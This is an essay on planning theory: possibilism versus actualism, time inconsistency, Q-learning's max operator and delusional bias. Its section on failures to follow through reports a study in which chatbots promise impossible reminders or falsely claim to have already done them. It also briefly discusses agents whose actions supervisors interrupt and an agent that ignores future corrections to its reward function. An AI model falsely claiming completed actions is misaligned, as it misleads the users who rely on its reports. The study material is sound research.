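# Should an AI agent treat its own future actions as choices or as predictions?

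## The question, and one example that shows what turns on it

An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some result, such as a person, a government or a computer program. When the result takes several steps, the agent has to choose the first step before it takes the later ones, and how good the first step is depends on what the agent does later. For example, accepting a piece of work is a good idea if the agent then does it. An agent that plans therefore has to assume something about its own future actions. Philosophers, economists, decision theorists and AI researchers have all worked on what it should assume, often using different terms.

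There are four common answers. On the choice view, the agent evaluates its current action as if it could also choose all its later actions now. On the prediction view, it evaluates its current action using a forecast of what it will do later. On the commitment view, it chooses a whole plan at the start and follows it, even when recalculating later would lead to a different choice. Planning as inference, a machine learning technique, treats later actions as unknowns and computes which are probable given that things go well.

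The commitment view has a long history in research on artificial agents. *Proactive AI* (2026), which describes a chatbot that plans its own future messages, adopts the idea of the philosopher Michael Bratman and his colleagues that a plan is a partial commitment. An agent with a plan has already settled some matters, so it does not have to decide everything again at every moment.

### How an agent plans

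A decision tree is the usual way to represent a choice made in several steps. The tree has points where the agent chooses and points where the result depends on chance, with a branch for each thing that can happen there. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome that has a value.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation it may meet, including situations that never arise. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, write a policy as π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Their subject is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. The aim there is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

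J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so unless γ is 0, each reward counts for less than the same reward one step earlier. E stands for expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a 30% chance of 10 and a 70% chance of nothing have an expected value of 3.

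To find the best path through a decision tree, planners normally start at the end and work backwards, a method called backward induction. No further choices follow the last choice point, so the agent picks the branch with the highest value there. It then treats that choice point as an outcome with that value. The choice before it is now the last one, and the agent repeats the procedure until it reaches the present. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) describes this for an agent deciding when to stop a process. At the final date T, the agent must stop. Its decision at T−1 takes that into account, and its decision at T−2 accounts for both later decisions.

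Backward induction assigns a value to each later choice point. The choice view uses the value of the best branch available there, and the prediction view uses the value of the branch the agent will actually take. These values are usually the same. An example needs only two successive choices to show the difference, but one is too few because there is no later choice to evaluate.

### The professor and the review

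The philosopher Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) introduced the standard example in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate for comments on a paper. Good comments would win the student a first-rate job. If the professor declines, the student asks someone else, gets mediocre comments and ends up with a second-rate job. If the professor agrees and then does nothing, the student gets no job at all. The professor would in fact do nothing if she agreed. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter retold the story in 1986 with a friend's new book in place of the student's paper. Baker's *Knowing Yourself—and Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process* uses that version, in which the professor would notice merits in the book that other reviewers would miss, but will never write the review.

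Suppose declining the review is worth 4, accepting it and writing it is worth 10, and accepting it and stalling is worth −5. Let p be the probability that the agent would write the review if it accepted.

On the choice view, writing is an option for the agent, so accepting leads to 10. The agent accepts because 10 exceeds 4.

On the prediction view, the expected value of accepting is 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5, where p is the probability that the agent will later write. This exceeds 4, the value of declining, only if p exceeds 0.6. For an agent with a one-in-ten chance of writing, accepting is worth −3.5, so it should decline. In Smith's original story the professor is certain to stall, so p is 0 and accepting is worth −5.

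An agent that takes the commitment view adopts the policy "accept, then write" and later writes because it adopted that policy.

The agent may also be able to bind itself before accepting, so that it cannot stall. Accepting would then bring a certain 10. If the agent would otherwise have declined, binding is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to it. Binding is worth less to a more reliable agent. At p = 0.8, accepting is already worth 7 without binding, so binding adds only 3.

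| Chance p of writing | Value of accepting (15p − 5) | Prediction view | Most the agent should pay to bind itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | accept | 0 |
| 0.8 | 7 | accept | 3 |
| 0.6 | 4 | either | 6 |
| 0.1 | −3.5 | decline | 6 |
| 0 | −5 | decline | 6 |

An agent that plans on the choice view values accepting at 10 whatever p is, so it sees no value in the binding arrangement.

An unfinished plan raises this problem in a pure form only if it meets four conditions, which White lists in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*. The best course of action must take several steps over time. Finishing it must be up to the agent, with no outside obstacle or compulsion in the way. Starting and not finishing must be worse than not starting. And the agent must know all this, or have good reason to accept it. The professor is hard to advise because finishing is up to her. If a broken wrist would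 keep her from writing the review, nobody would tell her to accept. But she can write it, and if she doesn't, that will be of her own free will. For Baker, the puzzle is whether an agent's own will is part of the situation it faces, along with other people and its own skills, or whether the agent may leave its will out because it can change it. In ethics, the first answer is called actualism, which says that what the professor ought to do now depends on what she would do later, and the second is called possibilism, which says that it depends on what she could do later.

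### When the views agree

Which view the agent takes often makes no difference. Suppose the later self has the same goals and information as the earlier one, and full control of its acts. After accepting, it compares 10 with −5, as the earlier self did, and writes. So p is 1, and the prediction view's 15p − 5 equals 10, the same as under the choice view. Commitment makes no difference either, because recalculating at the second step leads to the same act as the original plan.

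The same reasoning works for longer plans. If an agent's goals and information haven't changed, it won't want to replace a step of the best overall plan when it gets there, because a plan with a better step would already have looked better at the start. The agent can also learn new information along the way without wanting to change its policy, provided the policy already covers how to respond to that information.

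The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports a proof by Peter Hammond about agents that reason backwards from their own later choices. Among these agents, only those that maximise expected utility and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability can always plan to follow the path that looks best at the start of a decision tree. So "the same goals" has to include an attitude to risk that is consistent with maximising expected utility.

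The other result concerns programs. Langlois and Everitt compare three targets for a learning algorithm. It can search for the whole policy with the highest return. It can value each step assuming that the best action follows. Or it can value each step assuming that its current policy's actions follow, and improve the policy until no change helps. These correspond roughly to the commitment, choice and prediction views. In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent acting in steps, all three lead to an optimal policy. But that model assumes that the agent's actions happen as the policy specifies. When Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption, the three targets can lead to different policies.

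### Four ways they come apart

The agent's goals may change from one step to the next. Ulysses, in the *Odyssey*, would most like to hear the Sirens and then sail home, but he knows that their song will make him want to stay for ever. So he has his crew tie him to the mast, accepting some humiliation in order to get home. The later Ulysses is free, informed and competent, but he wants something different from what he wanted before.

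Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that the passing of time alone can lead a person to abandon an earlier plan. Many people give extra weight to the present, and which moment counts as the present keeps changing. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) models such a person as a series of selves, each of which hands control to the next and weights its own costs more heavily by some factor b.

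The review example can be set up this way. Suppose writing the review has a benefit of 30 and takes 20 in effort, for a net value of 10, and that b is 2. On the day of the invitation, all the effort is in the future, so the agent counts it once and ranks writing (10) above declining (4) and stalling (−5). On the day of writing, the effort is in the present and counts double, so writing is worth 30 − 40 = −10 and the agent prefers stalling, at −5. Its preference has changed even though it has learned nothing new and nobody has interfered with it. With these figures, any b above 1.75 produces the same reversal.

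This is time inconsistency, where the plan the agent now judges best is not the one it will prefer when the later step arrives. Strotz also showed that avoiding it requires discounting the future at a constant rate, so that a reward at distance t from the present has weight k^t for some fixed k. Then the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, and the person confirms the old plan on reconsidering it. Strotz called this "the harmony case". The factor γ in the formula for J(π) discounts in exactly this way, so a standard reinforcement learning agent with a fixed reward function does not have this form of the problem.

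People can change an agent's reward function, the rule that scores its results. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent in a small grid world that is first rewarded for collecting rocks, although its user wants diamonds. The agent plans each step using its current reward function. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction to that function, push them all out again to make room for diamonds.

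Economists and decision theorists call a planner facing time inconsistency naive if it follows the choice view and sets off on whichever path looks best today. A sophisticated planner follows the prediction view, and a resolute planner follows the commitment view and sticks to the original plan. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), the sophisticated agent has a correct model of its own future decisions, while the naive agent wrongly assumes that its future self will value things as it does now. "Naive" is therefore a poor label for a possibilist, who can know that the professor will stall and still hold that she ought to accept.

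Even when an agent's goals don't change, something may prevent it from carrying out its decision. Langlois and Everitt's examples are a supervisor who steps in to stop a dangerous action and a robot with damaged motors. They model this with a function that turns the agent's policy into the actions that actually occur. In the review example, suppose the agent fully intends to write, but a supervisor cancels nine out of ten of its writing sessions and the result counts as stalling. Then p is 0.1 and accepting is worth −3.5, the same as for an agent that is merely lazy. The source of p makes no difference to the calculation under the prediction view. It might matter to a moral assessment, since this agent would not be to blame. The agent is also not time-inconsistent, because at the second step it still prefers its original plan.

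A more basic failure is that the agent cannot do what it planned. It may lack the skill, forget something it needed to know, or never have had the means. For example, a user asks a current chatbot for a reminder tomorrow morning, and it agrees even though it has no scheduler and will not run again until the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 293 similar requests in *Empty Commitments*. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public) failed in 45.9% of their responses, either by promising something impossible or by claiming to have already done it. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%. Adding a few factual sentences about the model's situation, such as that it runs only when the user sends a message, cut the small models' failures nearly in half in cases where they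 had no way to do what was asked.

Such an agent has drawn a nonexistent branch on the tree. The choice view counts only steps under the agent's control, so it does not recommend accepting a review the agent is unable to write. But an agent that is wrong about its own abilities can apply the choice view faithfully and still end up with −5.

The remaining source of divergence is other people, who may forecast what the agent will do and act on the forecast before the agent acts. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this produces time inconsistency even if the agent's goals never change. Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would rather that nobody built houses there, but if houses do go up, it prefers to protect them with dams and levees. Its best plan is to refuse protection, so that nobody builds. But people can see that the government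 would protect the houses once they were built, so they build them, and the army engineers then build the levees. Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone use it, but inventors who expect that will invent less.

By the time the government in this story chooses whether to build levees, the houses are there, so it takes them as given and ignores how its choice affects the residents' earlier decision to build. The government is not short-sighted, and the problem can arise even if it forecasts its own conduct perfectly. The residents don't need to be perfect forecasters either, since Kydland and Prescott point out that partial predictability is enough. A law against building on the plain would solve the problem, and so would a government that could keep to a rule of building no levees.

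The review takes this form if the editor invites only agents that seem likely to deliver. An agent that can be expected to write the review then benefits before it starts writing, while an agent known for stalling never gets a chance at the 10. The most disputed case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the choice the agent is now making.

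## Planning as if every later action were yours to choose

Moral philosophers, who call the choice view possibilism, have defended it most fully. Reinforcement learning researchers have built its assumption about later actions into one of their best-known algorithms, though usually not for philosophical reasons. Economists use the same assumption to describe people who keep abandoning their plans.

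### Possibilism

Possibilism says that a person ought to do something now if it belongs to the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the view to Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal, who reached it around 1970 while defending utilitarianism against a charge of incoherence. According to the charge, if a teacher ought to open the window and shut the door, then he ought to do each, so each act would need to have better results than the other, which is impossible. Prawitz and Westphal replied that each act is right because of the series it belongs to. Patricia Greenspan, Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman later defended the view at length. In Feldman's version, a person should do what she does in the best possible world she can still bring about.

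A lot depends on what "can" means. Holly Goldman's early work gave an account of "can" that suits possibilists, although the moral principle she proposed in 1976 was a form of actualism. On her account, a person can carry out a series of acts if she can perform the first, would then be able to perform the next, and so on to the end. Professor Procrastinate can therefore accept the review and write it, because she can accept it and will then be able to write it.

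The main argument for possibilism is that people shouldn't escape an obligation just because they would freely fail to meet it. Applied to the professor, it goes like this:

1. The professor can accept the review and then write it.
2. That is the best thing she can do, so she ought to do it unless something excuses her.
3. The only obstacle is that she would freely choose not to write.
4. Freely choosing to do wrong doesn't excuse anyone from an obligation.
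5. So she ought to accept and write.
6. Anyone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them.
7. So she ought to accept.

Goldman later rejected the sense of "can" that this argument needs. By 1978 she held that a person can do something later only if she would do it if she now wanted to. Perhaps no intention the professor forms today would lead her to write, in which case she fails this test. Goldman thought it pointless for a moral principle to recommend a series of acts that the person cannot carry out. Jackson and Pargetter object to a different step. They agree that the professor ought to accept and write, but deny that she therefore ought to accept.

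Two cases discussed in Timmerman and Swenson's *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People* (2019) show why the claim that free wrongdoing is no excuse is harder to give up. Gabi has $500. If she still has it tomorrow, she could use it to save three lives, but she would buy a tablet instead. Knowing this, she buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. Actualism implies that she has acted permissibly. Tammy has caught a stray cat. If she lets it go, she will catch it again and torture it for ten minutes, but if she tortures it for five minutes now, she will never do so again. Actualism implies that she ought to torture the cat now, though everyone agrees that she could leave it alone. Timmerman and Swenson still defend actualism, mainly by arguing that actualists can blame such people.

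Possibilism's advice is also more consistent over time. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman imagine that Alice's ex-partner has invited her to a wedding. Going and staying sober is worth 20, but if she went she would get drunk, which is worth −20. If she declined, she could spend the evening on research, worth 15, but she would in fact play video games, worth 5. Nothing she decides today would change how she would act in either case. The leading forms of actualism therefore imply today that she ought to decline and play games. When the evening comes, she can do the research simply by deciding to, so the same theories then imply that she ought to. The advice has reversed even though Alice has met every obligation along the way. Possibilism avoids this because the best series of acts from today includes the best act at each later point in the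 series.

### The worst outcome

The main objection to possibilism is that acting on it can lead to disaster. Possibilism implies that Alice ought to accept the invitation, because accepting is part of the series worth 20. But if she accepts, the result is −20. Cohen and Timmerman describe a worse case, in which she would drive home drunk and kill three pedestrians. Possibilism still implies that she ought to accept, however terrible the consequences.

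Possibilists answer by separating unconditional obligations from conditional ones. Alice's unconditional obligation is to go and stay sober. Given that she won't stay sober, she has a conditional obligation to decline. They also say that a friend who knows the professor will stall should tell her to decline, because that is the best the friend can do. Feldman compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

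This reply keeps the theory consistent but brings it much closer to actualism on how to plan. Someone who accepts the forecast of her own behaviour and acts on the conditional obligation will decline, as an actualist would. The two views then lead to the same next step, though they differ on what she has failed to do and perhaps on blame.

The concession matters more when morality isn't involved. Christopher Woodard's example is Smith, who is afraid of flying. The best thing for her is to buy a plane ticket and board, but if she buys the ticket she won't board and will have wasted the money, so buying it looks foolish. Zimmerman replies that control is what counts in moral and non-moral cases alike, and that boarding is under Smith's control. That makes possibilism consistent, but she would still waste her money by buying the ticket. An agent that plans in order to get results is in much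 the same position.

Possibilism can also excuse people from preparing to do the right thing. In one example, Apathetic Andy could play video games tonight and give his spare money to charity tomorrow, and no series of acts open to him is better. So possibilism permits the games. But Andy will donate only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. Possibilism gives him no reason to do this reading, because it treats tomorrow's donation as open to him whatever he does tonight.

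### The "max" in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent can often count on its later self in a way that Smith can't. The mathematics of optimal planning relies on this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, in two forms:

V∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV∗(s′)]

Q∗(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′)]

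V∗(s) is the value of state s if the agent acts optimally from there on. Q∗(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) defines it as the highest expected return achievable after that action. The sum runs over each possible next state s′ and reward r, weighted by their probability p. The term maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in the next state, regardless of which action the agent will actually take there.

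Often a program doesn't know these probabilities and has to learn from experience. Q-learning does this by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state and adjusting it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The part in square brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap to close. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes these updates as using values of "the best, not the actual, action".

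In the review example, with γ set to 1 and α to 0.5 for simplicity, the program might already have learned that writing is worth 10 and stalling −5, while its estimate for accepting starts at 0. Accepting brings no immediate reward, and the best next action is worth 10, so the estimate rises to 5. It rises to 7.5 the next time the program accepts, then to 8.75, and so on towards 10. This happens even if the program stalls nine times out of ten after accepting. The related algorithm SARSA, which learns from the actions actually taken, would arrive at −3.5.

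Programs take some poor actions by design while they are learning. Under the common ε-greedy rule, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, a program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it takes a random action to learn how good the alternatives are. If ε is 0.2, a program that estimates correctly that writing is better will still stall on one occasion in ten, and accepting will bring 8.5 on average instead of 10. Q-learning leaves this loss out of its estimates, which lets it learn the best policy while following a worse one, and even learn from actions that humans chose.

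Once training ends and the program stops exploring, it takes the action with the highest estimate in every state, so its behavior matches the max used in training. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), those estimates converge to Q∗ with probability 1 if the program keeps a separate entry for every state and action, explores enough and reduces its learning rate suitably. The case for the choice view is strongest when these conditions hold and the program has stopped exploring.

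### Replanning, and the planner who never learns

A common response to worries about the choice view is that an agent can make a full plan, take one step, and then plan again from wherever it ends up. This corrects many errors. For example, a delivery robot that takes a wrong turn can work out the best route from the new street and lose only a few minutes.

Replanning can only choose among the options that are left, though, so it can't undo the professor's mistake, which was to accept. Thinking again leads her to write if she still has her original goals, but it leads her to stall if she has a present bias.

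Strotz analysed this kind of replanning in his 1955 paper, using a person who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over time. At each date, she makes the best plan for whatever is left, but she follows only the first part of each plan before making another. Strotz saw nothing irrational in dropping an old plan that no longer looks best. He thought the mistake was failing to expect this change of plan, and he called a person who makes that mistake a "spendthrift".

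Suppose someone has 120 units of food for three days and gives each later day half the weight of the current one. If her enjoyment of a day's food is the logarithm of the amount, she does best to divide the food in proportion to the weights. On the first day the weights are 1, ½ and ½, so she plans to eat 60, 30 and 30. On the second day she has 60 left and the weights are 1 and ½, so she eats 40 and leaves 20. This is worse than her original plan, judged by her first-day weights.

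The economist Robert Pollak called this planner naive in 1968 and compared her with a sophisticated one. According to *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight* (Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner, 2021), Pollak proved that the two consume the same amounts when enjoyment is logarithmic. In the example, the sophisticated planner knows on the first day that she will later split the remainder two to one, but 60 is still her best first portion. So a false assumption about one's future self can be harmless if it doesn't change the current step. It does change the current step in the review example, where only the naive agent accepts.

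Naive planners can also be hard to spot. Borissov and colleagues show that, with logarithmic utility, a naive planner who has a discount factor of 0.95 per period and also halves the weight of everything after the present consumes exactly as a consistent planner with a discount factor of about 0.905 would. An observer would see a slightly impatient person who keeps to her plans. They also prove that this match is unusual. Within the standard family of utility functions they study, and when people foresee prices correctly, it holds only if utility is logarithmic or the interest rate is constant.

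Strotz thought that people who keep abandoning their plans may learn to distrust themselves. Planning as if every later action were a choice gives them no way to learn this, because it ignores whether they kept their earlier plans. A "TI-ignoring" (time-inconsistency-ignoring) AI agent also ignores its record, and plans with its current reward function as if nobody would ever change it.

### Delusional bias

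Q-learning's guarantee depends on a separate entry for every state and action, and most real problems have far too many states for that. Programs instead estimate Q with a function that has a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. Changing one parameter changes the estimates for many states, so the program may be unable to combine the best action in one state with the best action in another.

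In *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018), Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier identified an error that follows from this and called it delusional bias. The max picks the best action in each next state separately, without checking whether any single policy the program can represent would take all those actions.

Their example has four states in a row and two actions, here called "walk" and "exit". Walking leads to the next state, and walking on from the fourth ends the episode with a reward of 2. Exiting ends the episode with nothing, except in the first state, where it pays 0.3 and gives a one-in-ten chance of jumping to the fourth state. The best policy is to walk all the way, for a value of 2. But the program has only two parameters, x and y, from which to build all its estimates:

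| State | Estimate for walking | Estimate for exiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8x | y |
| 2 | 0.8x | 0 |
| 3 | −x | 0 |
| 4 | −x | y |

The program takes whichever action has the higher estimate. It walks in state 2 only if x is positive, and in state 3 only if x is negative, so it can never walk all the way. The best it can do is exit in state 1 and walk if it lands in state 4, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Setting x to −2 and y to 0.5 achieves this.

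Q-learning doesn't find these settings. When x is negative, walking in state 3 has a positive estimate, and the max passes that value back to walking in state 2. To raise the estimate in state 2, the update has to increase x, which lowers the state 3 estimate that prompted the update. With ε at 0.5, x settles at about −0.235 and y at about 0.279. In state 4 the program then rates exiting (0.279) above walking (0.235), so it gives up the reward of 2, and its policy is worth only 0.3.

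The limited function does not fully explain this result, since it can represent the policy worth 0.5. Q-learning found that policy when Lu and colleagues left out the updates that relied on incompatible choices. They also constructed a case in which a program trained only on immediate reward learned a better policy than one trained to give all later rewards full weight, even when both were scored with later rewards at full weight. The second program did worse because its training counted rewards from impossible combinations of later actions.

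Delusional bias differs from the professor's problem because no setting of x lets the program walk in both states, whereas the professor could write the review but won't. The max still includes the value of walking in both, because it is taken separately for each later choice.

Lu and colleagues addressed this problem by storing each value together with the choices it depends on, and discarding combinations that no available policy could produce. In a small grid world where the program again had few parameters, the standard methods learned worthless policies in 19 of 20 trials, while the new method came close to the best possible result. But the new method was impractical for large neural networks because it needed a table of values and an exact test of which choices are compatible.

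Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, replaced the exact test with a penalty that discourages a network from contradicting the choices behind its earlier updates. With a single penalty setting, this improved on standard deep Q-learning in 11 of 19 Atari games. They then added a search over several candidate networks and tested the full method on 59 games, where the average score rose by 189% over the original network. A few very large gains inflate that average, and part of the benefit came from having several candidates. Compared with a baseline that also trained 16 candidates but had no penalty, the full method scored at least 10% higher in 16 games, higher by a smaller margin in 19, about the same in 16 and lower in 8. Delusional bias therefore seems to occur in practice, but correcting it helps a lot only in some games. Su and colleagues note that the bias may not arise in policy-gradient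 methods, which adjust the policy directly.

The max doesn't cause all the trouble with limited functions. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) places delusional bias within a wider problem that comes from alternately estimating a policy's value and switching to the actions that look best. Programs that do this can cycle between policies indefinitely, even if they learn from complete records of what actually happened.

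*Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) analyses how a Q-learner's behaviour during training affects its stability, using a learner with one parameter and two actions. Learning was stable in all three cases examined when the program favoured the actions it currently rated highly, but in only one when it chose actions without regard to its estimates, for example by tossing a coin. So although Q-learning values each step without considering what the agent will actually do later, whether it learns reliably can still depend on what the agent does during training.

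## Predicting what you will do and choosing only the present step

On the prediction view, an agent chooses only its present step and treats everything after it, including its own later actions, as a consequence.

People already use predictions to plan around everything except their own future actions. A lender, for example, cares more about whether a borrower will repay than whether he could. An agent that doesn't treat its own later actions the same way ignores information, as the professor does if she agrees to write a review she is certain she will never write.

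### Actualism

Jackson and Pargetter gave the best-known defence of this view in ethics. They hold, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an option's value is the value of what would in fact happen if the agent took it, including whatever else she would do then or later. They reply to possibilists that accepting the review is part of the professor's worst series of acts as well as her best, and that she would follow the worst one if she accepted.

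Their theory oddly implies that the professor ought to say no and also ought to say yes and then write, though she can't do both. Their answer, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that she ought to say no only because she would not write if she said yes. If she did say yes and write, that reason would not hold, so she would have had no obligation to say no and would have done everything she ought. The two obligations come from different sets of options. In another passage, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separate the question of how to evaluate options from that of which set of options to consider.

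This makes the theory consistent, but someone who has to answer the editor today still needs to know which set to use. Holly Goldman's 1976 version and a similar one by Jordan Howard Sobel give a single answer because they start with the acts available immediately. In Goldman's example, the best thing Jones could do is go to the office, attend a faculty meeting and vote for a language requirement. But if she went in, she would discourage a student from getting psychiatric help, so on Goldman's view she ought to stay at home and work on her lectures.

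An actualist also has to list each option separately. Portmore's *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control* describes a woman who is about to give a rival a glass of arsenic. She could instead give her water, or drain cleaner, which would injure the rival without killing her. If the only options listed are giving drain cleaner and not giving it, she should give drain cleaner according to actualism, because otherwise she would give arsenic. Comparing all three drinks avoids this absurd result. A planning program can avoid the problem by comparing all the actions available now, without grouping the alternatives as "not this one".

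Critics also object that actualism excuses bad conduct, as in the cases of Gabi's tablet and Tammy's cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill the one person today. Jackson and Pargetter can add that doing so violates his obligation to kill nobody over the two days, but Goldman's and Sobel's versions of actualism don't allow that claim.

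If no resolution the murderer could make today would stop him tomorrow, killing one person does lead to nine fewer deaths. The objection then seems to be mainly about blame, since he is treating his own future crimes as events that happen to him. But perhaps he will kill ten people tomorrow only because he hasn't decided not to, in which case the forecast is a poor basis for his plan.

### What the agent can secure now

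In one variant of the professor's story, she would accept only to harm the student with a false promise. Because she would stall if she accepted, simple actualism implies that she ought to decline. But she would stall only because of an intention she is free to change now. If she decided today to accept and write, she would do both.

Securitism, which Douglas Portmore defended in 2011, handles this case better. It counts a course of action as an option only if the agent can secure it now, meaning that she could form an intention that, together with attitudes she may reasonably hold, would lead her to carry it out. She ought to follow the best of these options. The spiteful professor should therefore accept and write, while the original professor should decline if she would stall no matter what she resolved today.

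The intention doesn't have to include every step. A new student may be able to secure a PhD without yet being able to intend the argument of her dissertation. But the attitudes involved must be reasonable. Suppose Doug will eat a healthy dinner at six only if he persuades himself at two that his life depends on it. He has no obligation to hold this irrational belief, so at two he has no obligation to eat the healthy dinner either.

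Portmore argues that an agent shouldn't take a later or simultaneous act as given if she has as much control over it now as over the act she is considering. In his example, a doctor can cure a patient by injecting two drugs at once, one with each hand. Either drug alone would kill him, and with neither he would live in pain. She plans to kill him by giving only one. If she took it as given that she won't give both, she should give him nothing. But she controls both hands equally, so she should give both drugs.

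An agent that works with probabilities can apply the same principle by forecasting separately for each intention it could form. For example, the professor's chance of writing might be 0.1 if she accepts with vague good intentions and 0.8 if she also sets aside Thursday morning. Accepting is worth −3.5 in the first case and 7 in the second, so she should accept and set aside the morning. If she looked only at her past record, she might miss this option.

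Securitism's requirements can change over time. In a case based on one by Jacob Ross, Sally is a decent person whom kidnappers will corrupt over the next five years. Nothing she can intend today would keep her from killing someone then, but she could make sure she kills one person instead of two. Portmore's securitism therefore implies today that she ought to kill one person in five years. When the day comes, she will be able to refrain, and the theory will then imply that she ought to kill nobody. Ross revised the theory so that at both times it requires her to kill nobody. A securitist can reply that people should treat a future self they can't control as they would treat another person.

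Timmerman and Cohen, in *Actualism and possibilism*, argue that securitism has the same problems as actualism, since a person whose vices are strong enough to defeat any present resolution still escapes the obligation. They propose hybridism, which has two kinds of "ought". In their example, Ellen has invited her friend Brandi to a concert. Brandi could go and be supportive, but Ellen is a mediocre musician, and Brandi would get irritated and hurt her. On their view, Brandi morally ought to accept and practically ought to decline. She would meet all her obligations if she always did what she morally ought to do. Doing what she practically ought to do would minimize her wrongdoing, given her faults.

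Michael McKinsey had proposed something similar in 1979, with a level of obligation for each better course of action. Suppose Ben can press no button, or one of three buttons that kill one, two and three people respectively. If he presses the third, he has violated a first-level obligation to press none, a second-level obligation to press the first, and a third-level obligation to press the second.

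Like the possibilists' conditional obligations, hybridism's practical "ought" leads to the same next step as the prediction view.

Most of this debate assumes there is already a fact about what a person would freely do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for people who think freedom requires an open future. The calculation in the review example uses only a probability, so it doesn't need such a fact.

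### Managing yourself or making excuses

White begins with the example of a friend who has come into some money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that he shouldn't, and says he is only making a prediction. Something is wrong with his attitude, because he is speculating about something he ought to decide. But people who ignore their own weaknesses cause avoidable harm, so White tries to distinguish managing a fault from giving in to it.

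Predicting a choice you are making right now doesn't help you make it. Suppose you are deciding whether to get out of bed and think you will probably stay there. That prediction is no reason to stay, and if it persuaded you to get up, it would no longer be true. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi made this argument, which Levi summarised as "deliberation crowds out prediction". White accepts the argument but points out that it doesn't rule out using a prediction of a later choice to make an earlier one.

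Berislav Marušić objects more broadly that people who predict their own free actions from evidence are evading a decision, since they treat something that is up to them as if it weren't. White answers with a case about Mother's Day. You could call your mother and be kind, but you usually end up saying something cruel. Resolving to be kind won't settle the matter, because you expect to abandon the resolution once she asks about your love life, so you send an email instead. You can admit this and still accept that you would be responsible for the cruelty if you called.

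An expected-value calculation, of the kind Jackson defended in 2014, supports the same advice. It can also support trying when failure is likely. White imagines a criminal, Green, standing outside a police station. If he goes in to confess, he will probably walk straight out without saying a word. But confessing matters a great deal and he loses little by trying, so he should go in.

White thinks the calculation also permits too much. Pierre has promised to keep a friend's embarrassing secret, but he is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal it sooner or later. He reasons that he may as well tell it today, when it would impress the popular crowd. A man on a diet expects to break it soon and decides he might as well have the pizza. Their calculations may be correct, but both seem to be making excuses. Selfishness doesn't explain what is wrong, since Pierre would still seem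 to be making an excuse if he told the secret to cheer somebody up.

White's explanation compares three courses of action: the best one, the second best, and starting the best one but failing to finish. A person who expects to fail may choose the second best, but only for reasons that don't also count against the best course. The reasons for the best course already outweigh those against it, and expecting to fail doesn't change that. Wanting to spare your mother's feelings is no reason against a kind phone call, so it can justify the email. Pierre's wish to impress people is a reason against keeping the secret, and his duty to his friend already outweighs it, so it can't justify telling. White calls this rule an anti-opportunism constraint. The constraint would still allow Pierre to tell the secret now if he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do his friend more damage.

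The professor can therefore decline because mediocre comments are better for the student than none, but she can't justify declining by pointing to better-paid work if the pay wasn't a good enough reason to turn down the review in the first place.

White is less sure about Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps her last pack because she will probably relapse and a new one costs $10. Saving money is compatible with quitting, so the constraint allows her to keep the pack. But throwing it away would help her quit, and White suggests that acts that support a person's better intentions may deserve extra weight. An expected-value calculation might be enough to favor throwing the pack away, since even a small increase in her chance of quitting is probably worth more than $10.

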